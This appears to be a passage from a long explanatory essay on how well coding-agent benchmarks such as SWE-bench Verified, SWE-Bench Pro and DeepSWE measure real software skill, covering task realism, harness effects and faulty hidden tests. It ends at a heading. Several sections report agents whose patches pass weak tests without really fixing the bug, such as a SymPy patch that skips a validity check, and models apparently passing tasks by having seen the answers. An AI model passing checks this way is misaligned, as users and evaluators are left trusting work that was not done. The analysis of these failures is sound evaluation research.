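A task can come from a real project without being typical of software work. Scale AI counted 161 tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified that need changes to only one or two lines. Developers do make such changes, but the company argues that work in large businesses often involves several files and hundreds of lines.

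Where a task comes from may still affect how realistic it is. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that experts who write terminal tasks drift towards puzzles because they want the tasks to be hard. They instead built a benchmark from recordings of command-line sessions that developers share on the website asciinema. Their software produced 1,530 tasks from 80,870 recordings, and the team checked 200 of the tasks by hand. Scores on those 200 correlated only weakly with scores on Terminal-Bench (r = 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation). About 91% of the commands in the new benchmark do not appear in Terminal-Bench.

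This suggests that expert-written tasks miss something, although it doesn't show that they miss it because experts wrote them. The two benchmarks also cover different tools and kinds of work, and a correlation based on eight models and six agents is imprecise. Most of the recordings were planned demonstrations, and they lose much of their realism when they are turned into tasks. A language model removes the typing errors and failed attempts and writes an instruction that names the exact file where the answer must go.

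### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such conditions matter. They listed 16 "messiness" factors, features they thought made real work harder than their test tasks and were likely to affect agents. The table groups the factors by subject.

| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| The problem | It comes from or represents a real job, and nobody has simplified it. It has an unusual feature that rules out a routine solution. |
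| Room for error | A limited resource can run out. The agent cannot easily return to the starting point. An early mistake can permanently lower the score. |
| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself. It is hard to tell which effects the agent caused. An opponent exploits weaknesses. Several agents or processes need coordinating in real time. |
| Success | Scoring is not fully automatic. A result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless. The agent must make choices without knowing exactly how the scoring works. The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer. |
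| Preparation | The agent must find out things it could not have known. It must build itself a tool or change its own code. It must improve its own general ability. |

A task gets one point out of 16 for coming from a real source, but not if its designers deliberately cut it down to an easier part of the original job.

Two contractors and a researcher labelled 97 tasks from HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks, and the seven eight-hour machine-learning research tasks that make up RE-Bench. The HCAST tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. Each task received one point for every factor present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

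Messy tasks also tend to be long, so the team had to separate the two effects. It first predicted each model's chance of success from length alone:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and gives 0.5 when t equals h. The team then subtracted the predicted success rate from the actual one and compared the difference with the messiness score. On HCAST, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If length alone predicts 60% success, three extra points would lower the prediction to about 36%.

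Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length did not (R² = 0.25). The team also warns that it chose factors it expected to trouble the models of the time, which could exaggerate the effect.

The formula may cause another problem because it assumes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since messier tasks are usually longer, a poor fit for length could look like an effect of messiness. Nobody has reported how much of the 8 points this would explain.

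Models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. Success rates were lower in the messier group but showed no sign of levelling off. This is good evidence that progress extended to messy tasks, at least those with messiness scores up to 8. Much of the work needed to automate an engineer's job would score higher, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out slower progress on that work.

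They also made one task messier on purpose. The original task was to find a fact from an "AR report" somewhere in a set of folders. In the new version, they gave the files and folders meaningless names and left the report's name out of the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 50% of its attempts instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading phrase, it searched more widely. This is a single task, but it shows that the same change can make work harder for people and easier for a model.

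### What is a pass rate supposed to measure?

Whether a missing property matters depends on the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Using a frozen copy of the code matters little in a test of bug fixing, but it would ruin a test of keeping a live service running. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues therefore studied the construct validity of nine benchmarks that appear in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

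Several kinds of evidence can support construct validity. The tasks should cover every part of the ability (content validity). Different measures of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different abilities should diverge (discriminant validity). Scores should also predict results that depend on the ability, such as how much of an agent's code a project accepts (predictive validity). If Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld both aim to measure skill at the command line, their weak correlation counts against the convergent validity of at least one of them.

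Berndt and colleagues found enough information to analyse the aims of eight benchmarks. Only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual (a set of 300 issues in nine programming languages), explicitly define the ability they measure. For the other six, the team had to infer the ability from descriptions of the tasks. They inferred "software development capability" for SWE-Bench Pro because its paper claims that the benchmark captures the complexity and diversity of real-world development.

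Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, and for five of them it is the only main measure. SWE Atlas also reports rubric scores, as does FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks written by projects' own maintainers. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, has agents build whole web applications and measures how many of the things a user might do in them work. A pass rate for writing code changes, even if accurate, may be no evidence that an agent can understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain it over time.

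Of the seven benchmarks whose task information could be checked, six name the project that each task comes from and four give its programming language, but only two report difficulty. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, and SWE-Bench Pro marks each task as hard or not. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether an agent scores higher on one benchmark than on another because of its strengths or just because the tasks are easier.

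An estimate of a task's difficulty depends on who is assumed to be doing it. Reviewers of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long tasks would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four of the tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Berndt and colleagues call their study preliminary and say it identifies possible threats to validity without establishing that any benchmark is invalid. One author extracted the definitions with help from a language model. The team did not systematically audit how the benchmarks' builders validated them, so the builders may have done checks that the study does not count. The team recommends treating each score as evidence of the specific abilities that the tasks require. For SWE-Bench Pro, that means the ability to make a well-described change to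 a large codebase that nobody else is editing.

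## What do real tasks show about capability that synthetic tasks do not?

Researchers were comparing real and synthetic tasks before language models could write code, using editor tools that suggest the next piece of code, such as a function name. In a 2019 paper at ICSE, a software engineering conference, Hellendoorn and colleagues tested these tools on artificial examples and on 15,000 suggestions that 66 developers had accepted during their work. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023) recounts that the tools were less accurate on the real completions, confirming an earlier finding by Proksch and colleagues. Accuracy fell sharply on the difficult completions, where developers would most need help. The average score on a test made up mostly of easy examples would not show this drop.

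Language models showed a similar gap in 2023. The best ones could solve most HumanEval problems, but Claude 2 resolved only 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that this gap has no single explanation. To isolate the effect of real code, researchers need to give models the same task on real and synthetic code.

### The same job on invented and real code

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) came close to this by having seven models write Python classes. A class bundles data with the functions that use it, called methods. The recipe program might have a class that stores a recipe's ingredients, with a method for halving them. For each class, a model received a skeleton containing the methods' names, their inputs and the developers' descriptions, and had to fill in all the code in one go.

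The synthetic classes were the 100 that researchers wrote by hand for ClassEval. The 400 real classes came from established open-source projects. Half were from a collection the models had probably seen in training, and half were from repositories created after 31 March 2025, too late for the models to have trained on them. The team scored each class by the share of its tests that passed, which is more lenient than SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule.

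The seven models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 84–89% on the synthetic classes and 25–34% on the real ones. Six of them did about equally well on the older and newer real classes, so familiarity with the older code does not seem to have helped much. The models also failed in different ways on synthetic and real classes, and the table shows how often each Python error message appeared among the failed tests.

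| Error | What went wrong | Synthetic classes | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | the code ran, but a test found a wrong result | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | the code asked an object for data or a method it did not have | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | the code used a value of the wrong kind | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | the code used a name that nothing had defined | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
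| All others | | 9.3% | 23.0% | 12.7% |

The models' code for the invented classes in ClassEval usually ran but gave a wrong answer, while their code for real classes usually crashed because it relied on a false assumption about other code. A developer who saw only the ClassEval results would try to improve the models' logic, although most failures on real code had a different cause.

Some of these failures may come from the test setup, because a skeleton leaves out the rest of the project. In the team's example, one method has to return a website's domain, and the human version does this by calling `get_domain`, a function outside the class. `get_domain` doesn't appear in the skeleton, so an engineer with only the skeleton would have to guess too. An agent working in the repository could look it up.

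The tests were not equivalent either. A program called Pynguin generated them from the human-written classes, and they covered 93.2% of the branches (the alternative routes code can take at each decision) in the synthetic classes but only 58.7% in the real ones. In a sample the team read, tests for the synthetic classes mostly compared simple values, while tests for the real classes checked the types of objects and relied on outside packages. This difference alone would produce more type and attribute errors on the real classes.

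Rahman and colleagues checked several of these explanations. The gap was almost as wide among classes with few links to other code, and adjusting for test coverage barely reduced it. Deleting every description from the skeletons lowered scores by at most about 3 points. When some descriptions were missing, adding the full code of two similar classes from other projects raised five models' scores by 4 to 7 points, a small part of the roughly 50-point gap. The study strongly suggests that scores on invented classes don't carry over to real ones. But no model saw the project around a real class, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from that missing context, and it is weak evidence of how an agent with access to the whole project would do.

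### Do real tasks rank models differently?

Someone choosing between two models mostly cares which is better. If real tasks lowered every model's score by the same amount, a cheap synthetic test would still pick the right one. Researchers check this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests:

ρ = 1 − 6 ∑d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The formula assumes there are no ties. A value of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

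Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, wanted to predict which base models would become good coding agents. A base model is an early version that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions or use tools. For ten openly available models, *Before They Can Solve* compares the base model's scores on short tests with the finished model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

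| Test of the base model | What the model does | Rank correlation with the finished model's SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | writes an invented function | −0.39 |
| MBPP | solves a beginner's problem | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | solves a programming-contest problem | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-O | predicts a program's output | 0.76 |
| RepoBench | completes code using other files in the same repository | 0.83 |

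With only ten models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations stronger than about 0.65. The HumanEval result therefore shows only that HumanEval scores didn't help predict how the models ranked as agents, not that models with better scores make worse agents.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the easier tests failed partly because their scores were too close together. The base models' MBPP scores ran from 67.2% to 86.0%, while the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores ran from 38.8% to 80.6%. But RepoBench scores were even closer together, between 73.2% and 82.8%, and RepoBench predicted the finished models' order best, so what the model has to do probably matters too. CRUXEval-O also did well although its problems involve no repository, so a test can be useful for ranking without being realistic. Different companies trained the finished models in different ways, so some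 of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the tests.

The same paper contains evidence that invented tasks can rank models much as real ones do. Its scores for finished models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses command-line jobs invented by experts, have a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation is 0.96 between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which both consist of real issues. Two models account for most of the difference between the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench rankings. Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth and sixth, respectively.

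A test of long synthetic tasks ranked these ten models in nearly the same order as a test of real issues. This suggests that how agents rank depends more on whether the test makes them work through a task with tools than on whether the task came from real work.

Scores on different tests drawn from real work can also be only weakly related. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) uses developers' real requests to change a piece of code. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with SWE-bench scores and 0.24 with scores on Aider Polyglot, a set of educational exercises. Each comparison covered 17 models, too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. *XREPOTEST* (2026), in which models write tests for code in repositories, found a moderate relationship between SWE-bench Verified scores and the share of a model's tests that passed, but almost none between those scores and another of its measures, code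 success rate.

Other comparisons suggest that no single ranking describes models' coding ability. In *DevBench* (2026), the rank correlations between six categories of coding task ranged from 0.16 to 0.74. JetBrains Research found that Qwen-2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct beat Qwen3-32B at completing code from Django but did worse on SWE-bench. The ranking can change even when the tasks stay the same. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 led with 56.8% when graders looked only at basic success. When they also considered taste and design, GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9%, the lowest of the four models listed, and Fable 5 led with 29.1%.

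A buyer should therefore look for a test that resembles the work the model will do. A synthetic test of completing half-written methods may be a better guide to a model's skill at that task than a test of fixing real bugs.

### Real tasks saturate too

A test can't rank models that all fail or all succeed. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five resolved no issues. The sixth, a Qwen model, resolved 20.2%, although its finished version ranked only fourth among the six finished models. Base models mostly fail because they can't operate the harness's tools, and Yu and colleagues think the Qwen model was more familiar with the format. For models this weak, a test on real issues gives little information about coding ability.

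Real tasks become too easy, just as synthetic ones do. Scale AI launched SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 because leading models were doing so well on SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. R&D World (2026), which compiled the companies' own figures, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, at 80.0%. Mythos 5 also reached 95.5% on Verified. Better models probably account for much of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro, but leaked answers and better harnesses could have contributed too. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, so a score of 80% must include some of them.

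When scores are this high, small differences between agents mean little. Suppose one agent resolves 404 of the 500 tasks in Verified and another resolves 400. If they get the same result on 480 tasks, their ranking depends on the other 20, which they split 12 to 8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied this kind of paired test to 254 public submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. At the top of Verified, it could not confirm any of the 29 differences between neighbouring entries. Earlier audits of other leaderboards had found this problem in a minority of pairs, 11 of 40 in one case and 4 of 9 in another.

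Newer benchmarks have spread the scores out again. Scores on DeepSWE, released in May 2026, spanned 70 points, compared with 30 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but scored 0% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that some mid-range models had looked better than they were. It could also just mean that DeepSWE's tasks are too hard for a small model, as SWE-bench's were for Claude 2.

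According to Epoch AI, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, runs every model through the benchmark's 113 tasks four times, using the same harness and no internet access. A copy of Datacurve's leaderboard from 20 June, posted in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), shows Claude Fable 5 at 70% (±4 points) and GPT-5.5 at 67% (±6 points). By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with 74.1%. Scores have risen more slowly than on SWE-Bench Pro, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

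FrontierSWE gives agents up to 20 hours for jobs such as speeding up a compiler or training a model that predicts protein structures. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that early agents spent an average of 11 hours on each task and failed almost all of them. In a later post, which Backlist reproduces, the benchmark's makers reported that Fable 5 "fully saturates" some tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* explains that each attempt at a task earns between 0 and 100% and the main score is the average over five attempts, so a score of 70% does not mean that a model completed 70% of the tasks.

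The table gives recent scores on three of the newer benchmarks. The DeepSWE figures come from *DeepSWE 1.1* on LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, and the dates are when the site recorded them.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Who ran or published it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta | 12 October |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind | 17 October |
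| DeepSWE v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic | 9 November |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | 22 September |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | Anthropic's launch figures | November |
| FrontierSWE v2 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | Anthropic's launch figures | November |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | Anthropic's launch figures | November |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI | September |

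Only Astra's DeepSWE score comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard. Google used the same harness but ran the test itself, and LLM Reference has no record of which harness Meta or Anthropic used. The 5-point gap between Muse Wonder Full and Astra amounts to five or six of the 113 tasks, so the table does not establish which model is best.

A benchmark doesn't need tasks that come from real work to challenge the best agents. People wrote the tasks for both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE instead of mining them from issues. Terminal-Bench became harder again when its tasks changed. Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% on version 2.1 by June, but the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks do come from real work, but it did not stay hard for long.

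### A score belongs to a model and its harness

R&D World's table lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own harness. The harness matters because the same model can score very differently in another one. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The model scored 79.8% in ForgeCode, 69.9% in Droid, 62.9% in the benchmark's own Terminus 2 and 58.0% in Claude Code, made by the model's developer, Anthropic. The highest and lowest scores differ by nearly 22 points, as much as some generations of models differ.

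A harness can affect the result at almost every step. Suppose an agent is fixing the half-egg bug and runs the recipe program's tests. One harness might show it the whole error message, while another cuts the message off before the line that names the faulty file. A harness might also prompt the agent to run the tests again before finishing, or accept its first answer. The same model can therefore have different information and different chances to correct itself, depending on the harness.

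If a better harness raised every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between models would still work as long as everyone used the same one. A simple formula shows what can go wrong:

s(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h)

The score s of model m in harness h is the sum of an overall average μ, the model's general advantage a(m), the harness's general advantage b(h), and the effect c(m, h) of how well the two fit together. Models rank in the same order in every harness when c is zero, but the order can change when it isn't. For example, model A might score 70% in one harness and 60% in another, while model B scores 65% and 66%, so A is better in the first harness and B in the second.

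Gorinova and colleagues argue that this fit matters in practice. They cite Fan and colleagues, who found that changing the model in a fixed harness could double or triple the share of tasks solved, and concluded that a harness's effectiveness depends on how it works with the model. One likely reason is that a model trained with one set of tools may do worse when a harness offers different ones.

The 22 points do not isolate the effect of the harness, though, because different teams submitted the entries. Some may have spent longer adjusting their harness to the public tasks, and teams may have chosen different effort settings, which control how much computation a model uses before it answers. On DeepSWE, one Anthropic model in LLM Reference's July listing scored 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at its maximum. Gorinova and colleagues also cite reports of smaller differences, between 4 and 10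 points, when Claude Opus 4.5 ran on SWE-bench Verified in standard and custom harnesses. Gorinova and colleagues all work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and would benefit if buyers focused more on what surrounds the model. But the Terminal-Bench scores come from a public leaderboard, so readers can check them.

Datacurve uses one harness for every model, which removes some of the confusion, but the results still only show how well each model works in that harness, which may suit some models better than others. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require every entry to state the versions of its model, harness, environment and tasks. They also want each team to include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model.

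Synthetic tasks have the advantage that their scores depend mostly on the model, because a model that writes one short function and stops has no tools to misuse and no long output to lose track of. Gorinova and colleagues accept that HumanEval and similar tests are suitable for measuring the model alone. Developers, however, use the model and harness together. A company that plans to use Opus 4.6 in Claude Code should expect a score closer to 58.0% than 79.8% on jobs like those in Terminal-Bench.

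## Do the hidden tests grade correctly?

A pass rate can't be more accurate than the tests behind it, and in a mined task those tests were written by a developer who wasn't trying to grade anyone else's work. The volunteer who fixes the recipe program can write a test that calls his new function by name, because his fix adds that function. He can also leave out checks for mistakes he knows he hasn't made.

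An agent that has read only the cook's report might give the function a different name, and the tests would then reject a correct change, which is a false rejection. Or the agent might make a mistake that the volunteer never considered, and the tests would pass a wrong or incomplete change, which is a false acceptance. False rejections lower a pass rate and false acceptances raise it, but they won't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different tasks and agents.

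### Correct changes that fail

A Pylint user wanted better diagrams from pyreverse, the part of the tool that draws a program's classes. Python developers can mark what kind of value a variable should hold, using notes called type hints, and pyreverse ignored them. The issue, which became the task pylint-4551, shows a short class with a variable `a` marked as text and asks for something like `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who did the work wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it:

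```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent could read the type hints and draw exactly the diagram the user wanted. But unless it also created a function with that name in that file, Python would stop at this line with an ImportError, and every test in the test file would fail. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of the name, but nothing in the issue requires it.

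In sympy-18199, the tests cover work that the task description leaves out. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the answer 0, which is correct when a is divisible by p. The pull request fixed this problem and two others that users had reported separately. The description mentions only the missing zero, but the tests check all three fixes. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing zero correctly and then fail the tests for the other two problems.

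Some tests in the original SWE-bench also require exact wording. In scikit-learn-14520, a user of a machine-learning package noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether he was missing something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work. The maintainers decided to retire it instead, and the hidden test requires a two-sentence warning that they worded in a discussion the agent cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI used this task as an example when it explained why SWE-bench needed screening.

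### A wrong change that passes

SymPy raises an error if a user tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates. It also lets users turn off automatic simplification with a setting called `evaluate`. In sympy-22714, a user who had turned it off got this error when creating the point (1, 2). With simplification off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned a value that Python treated as true, whatever the number was. The gold patch makes SymPy check whether the imaginary part is different from zero.

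An agent called CodeStory removed the error with a patch that skips the check when simplification is off. The point (1, 2) now works and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which the check was meant to prevent. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the fault with a test that tries to create such a point, which raises the error under the gold patch but not under CodeStory's.

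### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Tasks that good models keep failing are a sensible place to start looking for false rejections. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, like the function name in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. Another 5.1% had other faults.

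Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble passing, 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark. The number of faulty tasks still gives a rough ceiling on what a model should be able to score:

- 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks (49 with tests that are too narrow, 26 with tests that are too wide, and 7 others).
- 82 of the 500 tasks in Verified is 16.4%.
- A model that passed every other task and none of these would score 83.6%.

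The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 of the 500 tasks. If that model passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, it solved about 97% of the other 418. Epoch AI has described the error rate in Verified as "relatively low", and even with 82 faulty tasks, five out of six might be sound. The faulty tasks mattered little when the best models failed two thirds of the benchmark, but they could account for most of the failures of a model that scores 80%.

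The calculation assumes that a model cannot pass any of the 82 tasks without inside knowledge. OpenAI makes a weaker claim, calling them "extremely difficult or impossible". A model that knows a project's conventions may guess a function name, and o3 may have passed some of the tasks occasionally. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that it had seen the answers. If a model could pass 31 of the 82 without inside knowledge, the ceiling would be 89.8%.

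The calculation also assumes that the other 418 tasks are fair. That is reasonable for the 362 that o3 solved consistently. The reviewers did not confirm a fault in the remaining 56, but OpenAI says "at least" 59.4% of the reviewed tasks were faulty, so some of the 56 may be faulty too. Each additional faulty task would lower the ceiling by 0.2 points.

Models have since scored above the ceiling of about 84%. R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%, which is about 477 tasks if Anthropic ran all 500. At least 59 of those passes must be on tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged faulty. A model that scores above the ceiling must have passed some tasks by guessing what an unfair test checks for, or by already knowing it.

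### How many accepted changes are wrong?

OpenAI's February audit left out the tasks that o3 reliably passed, so it was not designed to find false acceptances. The 2024 screening did little to look for them either, because an optional comment was the only place where reviewers could report tests that were too easy to satisfy.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed all their tests on the full SWE-bench. The patches came from SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, running GPT-4. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged that 78 (31%) had passed only because the tests were weak: 32 were wrong, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. On Verified, they judged the same of 25 of 112 accepted patches (22%). These figures depend on the researchers' reading of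 the code, and a patch that changes a different file from the gold patch is not necessarily wrong.

Wang and colleagues relied more on running the code. They collected 877 patches that three agents had produced for Verified tasks and that had passed the hidden tests. They first ran every test file in each project, not just the ones that the original developer had edited, leaving out tests of formatting, such as stray spaces, and tests that gave inconsistent results. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. One changed how Django stores session data, and Django's own decoding function could no longer read the result.

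The team then built PatchDiff, a program that gives a language model the agent's patch, the gold patch and the related code. It prompts the model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches, about 30%. The table shows how the agents' scores change if the wrong or doubtful patches no longer count.

| Agent | Reported score | After running all the project's tests | After dropping every patch that PatchDiff distinguished from the gold patch |
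|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too harsh, because a patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be right. Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were right. They couldn't decide on the other 51. In one of the undecided cases, the issue required only that saving a Matplotlib chart not cause a crash. The agent's patch left the reloaded chart without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the gold patch kept the canvas available. Nobody had specified whether the user needed the canvas after reloading.

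If the error rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 suspicious patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches that PatchDiff didn't flag failed the projects' own tests. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%, so the agents' scores were about 6 percentage points too high. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Neither figure is precise, because the hand-checked sample is small.

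The agents in both studies are old, but better models don't make the tests any stronger. These studies cannot show whether a newer agent would make fewer mistakes for the tests to miss, or would fix the easy tasks properly and have its wrongly accepted fixes concentrated among the hard ones.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after recommending it. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and labelled 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation based on an estimate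 that 30% of the tasks were broken, which is between the two results.

Besides tests that were too strict, OpenAI found descriptions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that barely checked the requested feature. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate omits any flawed tasks the filter missed. Because the filter used records of failed attempts, it was probably better at finding unfair tests than weak ones.

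Datacurve had published its own audit of Pro in May, when it launched a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the outcome. According to VentureBeat, the company took 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By that standard, Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

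A simple formula shows how such errors would affect a score. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong patches that they accept. The expected pass rate is then

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Based on Datacurve's figures for Pro, a perfect agent would score 76%. An agent that actually solves 60% of the tasks would score about 49%, and one that solves 70% would score about 56%, so a ten-point difference between agents shrinks to less than seven.

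Datacurve's error rates can't hold for every model, because the best reported score on Pro's public tasks is 80.3%. The rates are averages over ten configurations, and a stronger model may be better at guessing the details that a strict test requires, or may have seen the solution. Thirty tasks is also a small sample, and repeated attempts at the same task add little because they tend to meet the same faulty test. The language model used as judge may also have made mistakes. OpenAI's larger audit supports the claim that many of Pro's tests are faulty, but not Datacurve's exact rates, because OpenAI counted broken tasks instead of wrong verdicts on patches. Neither of OpenAI's audits checks the very low error rates that Datacurve reports for its own product.

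### Tests that accept any valid design

Gorinova and colleagues argue that a benchmark should test what the software does, without favouring the original developer's implementation. For `nthroot_mod`, a test could try every whole number from 0 to p − 1, record which ones satisfy the equation, and compare that list with the function's answer. This test would accept any correct algorithm and catch the missing zero. For pyreverse, a test could run the tool on the user's example and check the resulting diagram, so the names of the helper functions would not matter.

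Grading is easiest when the correct answer is a mathematical fact. But the Pylint user asked for "something like" `a : String`, so a fair test would have to accept several formats, and somebody has to decide which. Wang and colleagues couldn't judge 51 patches because of the same problem. When an issue doesn't settle what the code should do, a strict test may reject work that the user would have liked, and a loose one may accept work that the user would have sent back. Gorinova and colleagues suggest that benchmarks that keep a single gold patch should at least state which of its behaviours are required and which are incidental.

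People who invent a task can write the description and the tests together, so the two are more likely to match. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour. SWE-Bench Pro tried to repair mined tasks by adding requirements and function names to the descriptions, but OpenAI still judged about 30% of the public tasks broken.

### Adding more tests

Running all of a project's tests is the simplest way to catch more wrong patches, because the tests already exist. But it would still miss patches that break something no developer thought to test. Of the 22 patches the team found to be certainly wrong, 11 had passed every test in their project.

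PatchDiff found some of these when general-purpose test generators did not. On 133 patches that all the tools could handle in principle, PatchDiff produced revealing tests for 56. Pynguin and CoverUp, which try to cover as much code as possible, produced none, mostly because they failed to run properly on these projects.

But PatchDiff uses the gold patch as the standard, so its tests can be unfair in the same way as the original ones. Adding all of them to a benchmark would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, because agents would be penalised for harmless differences from one developer's code. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that people check the tests and add only those that expose a real mistake.

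### Checking tasks with AI

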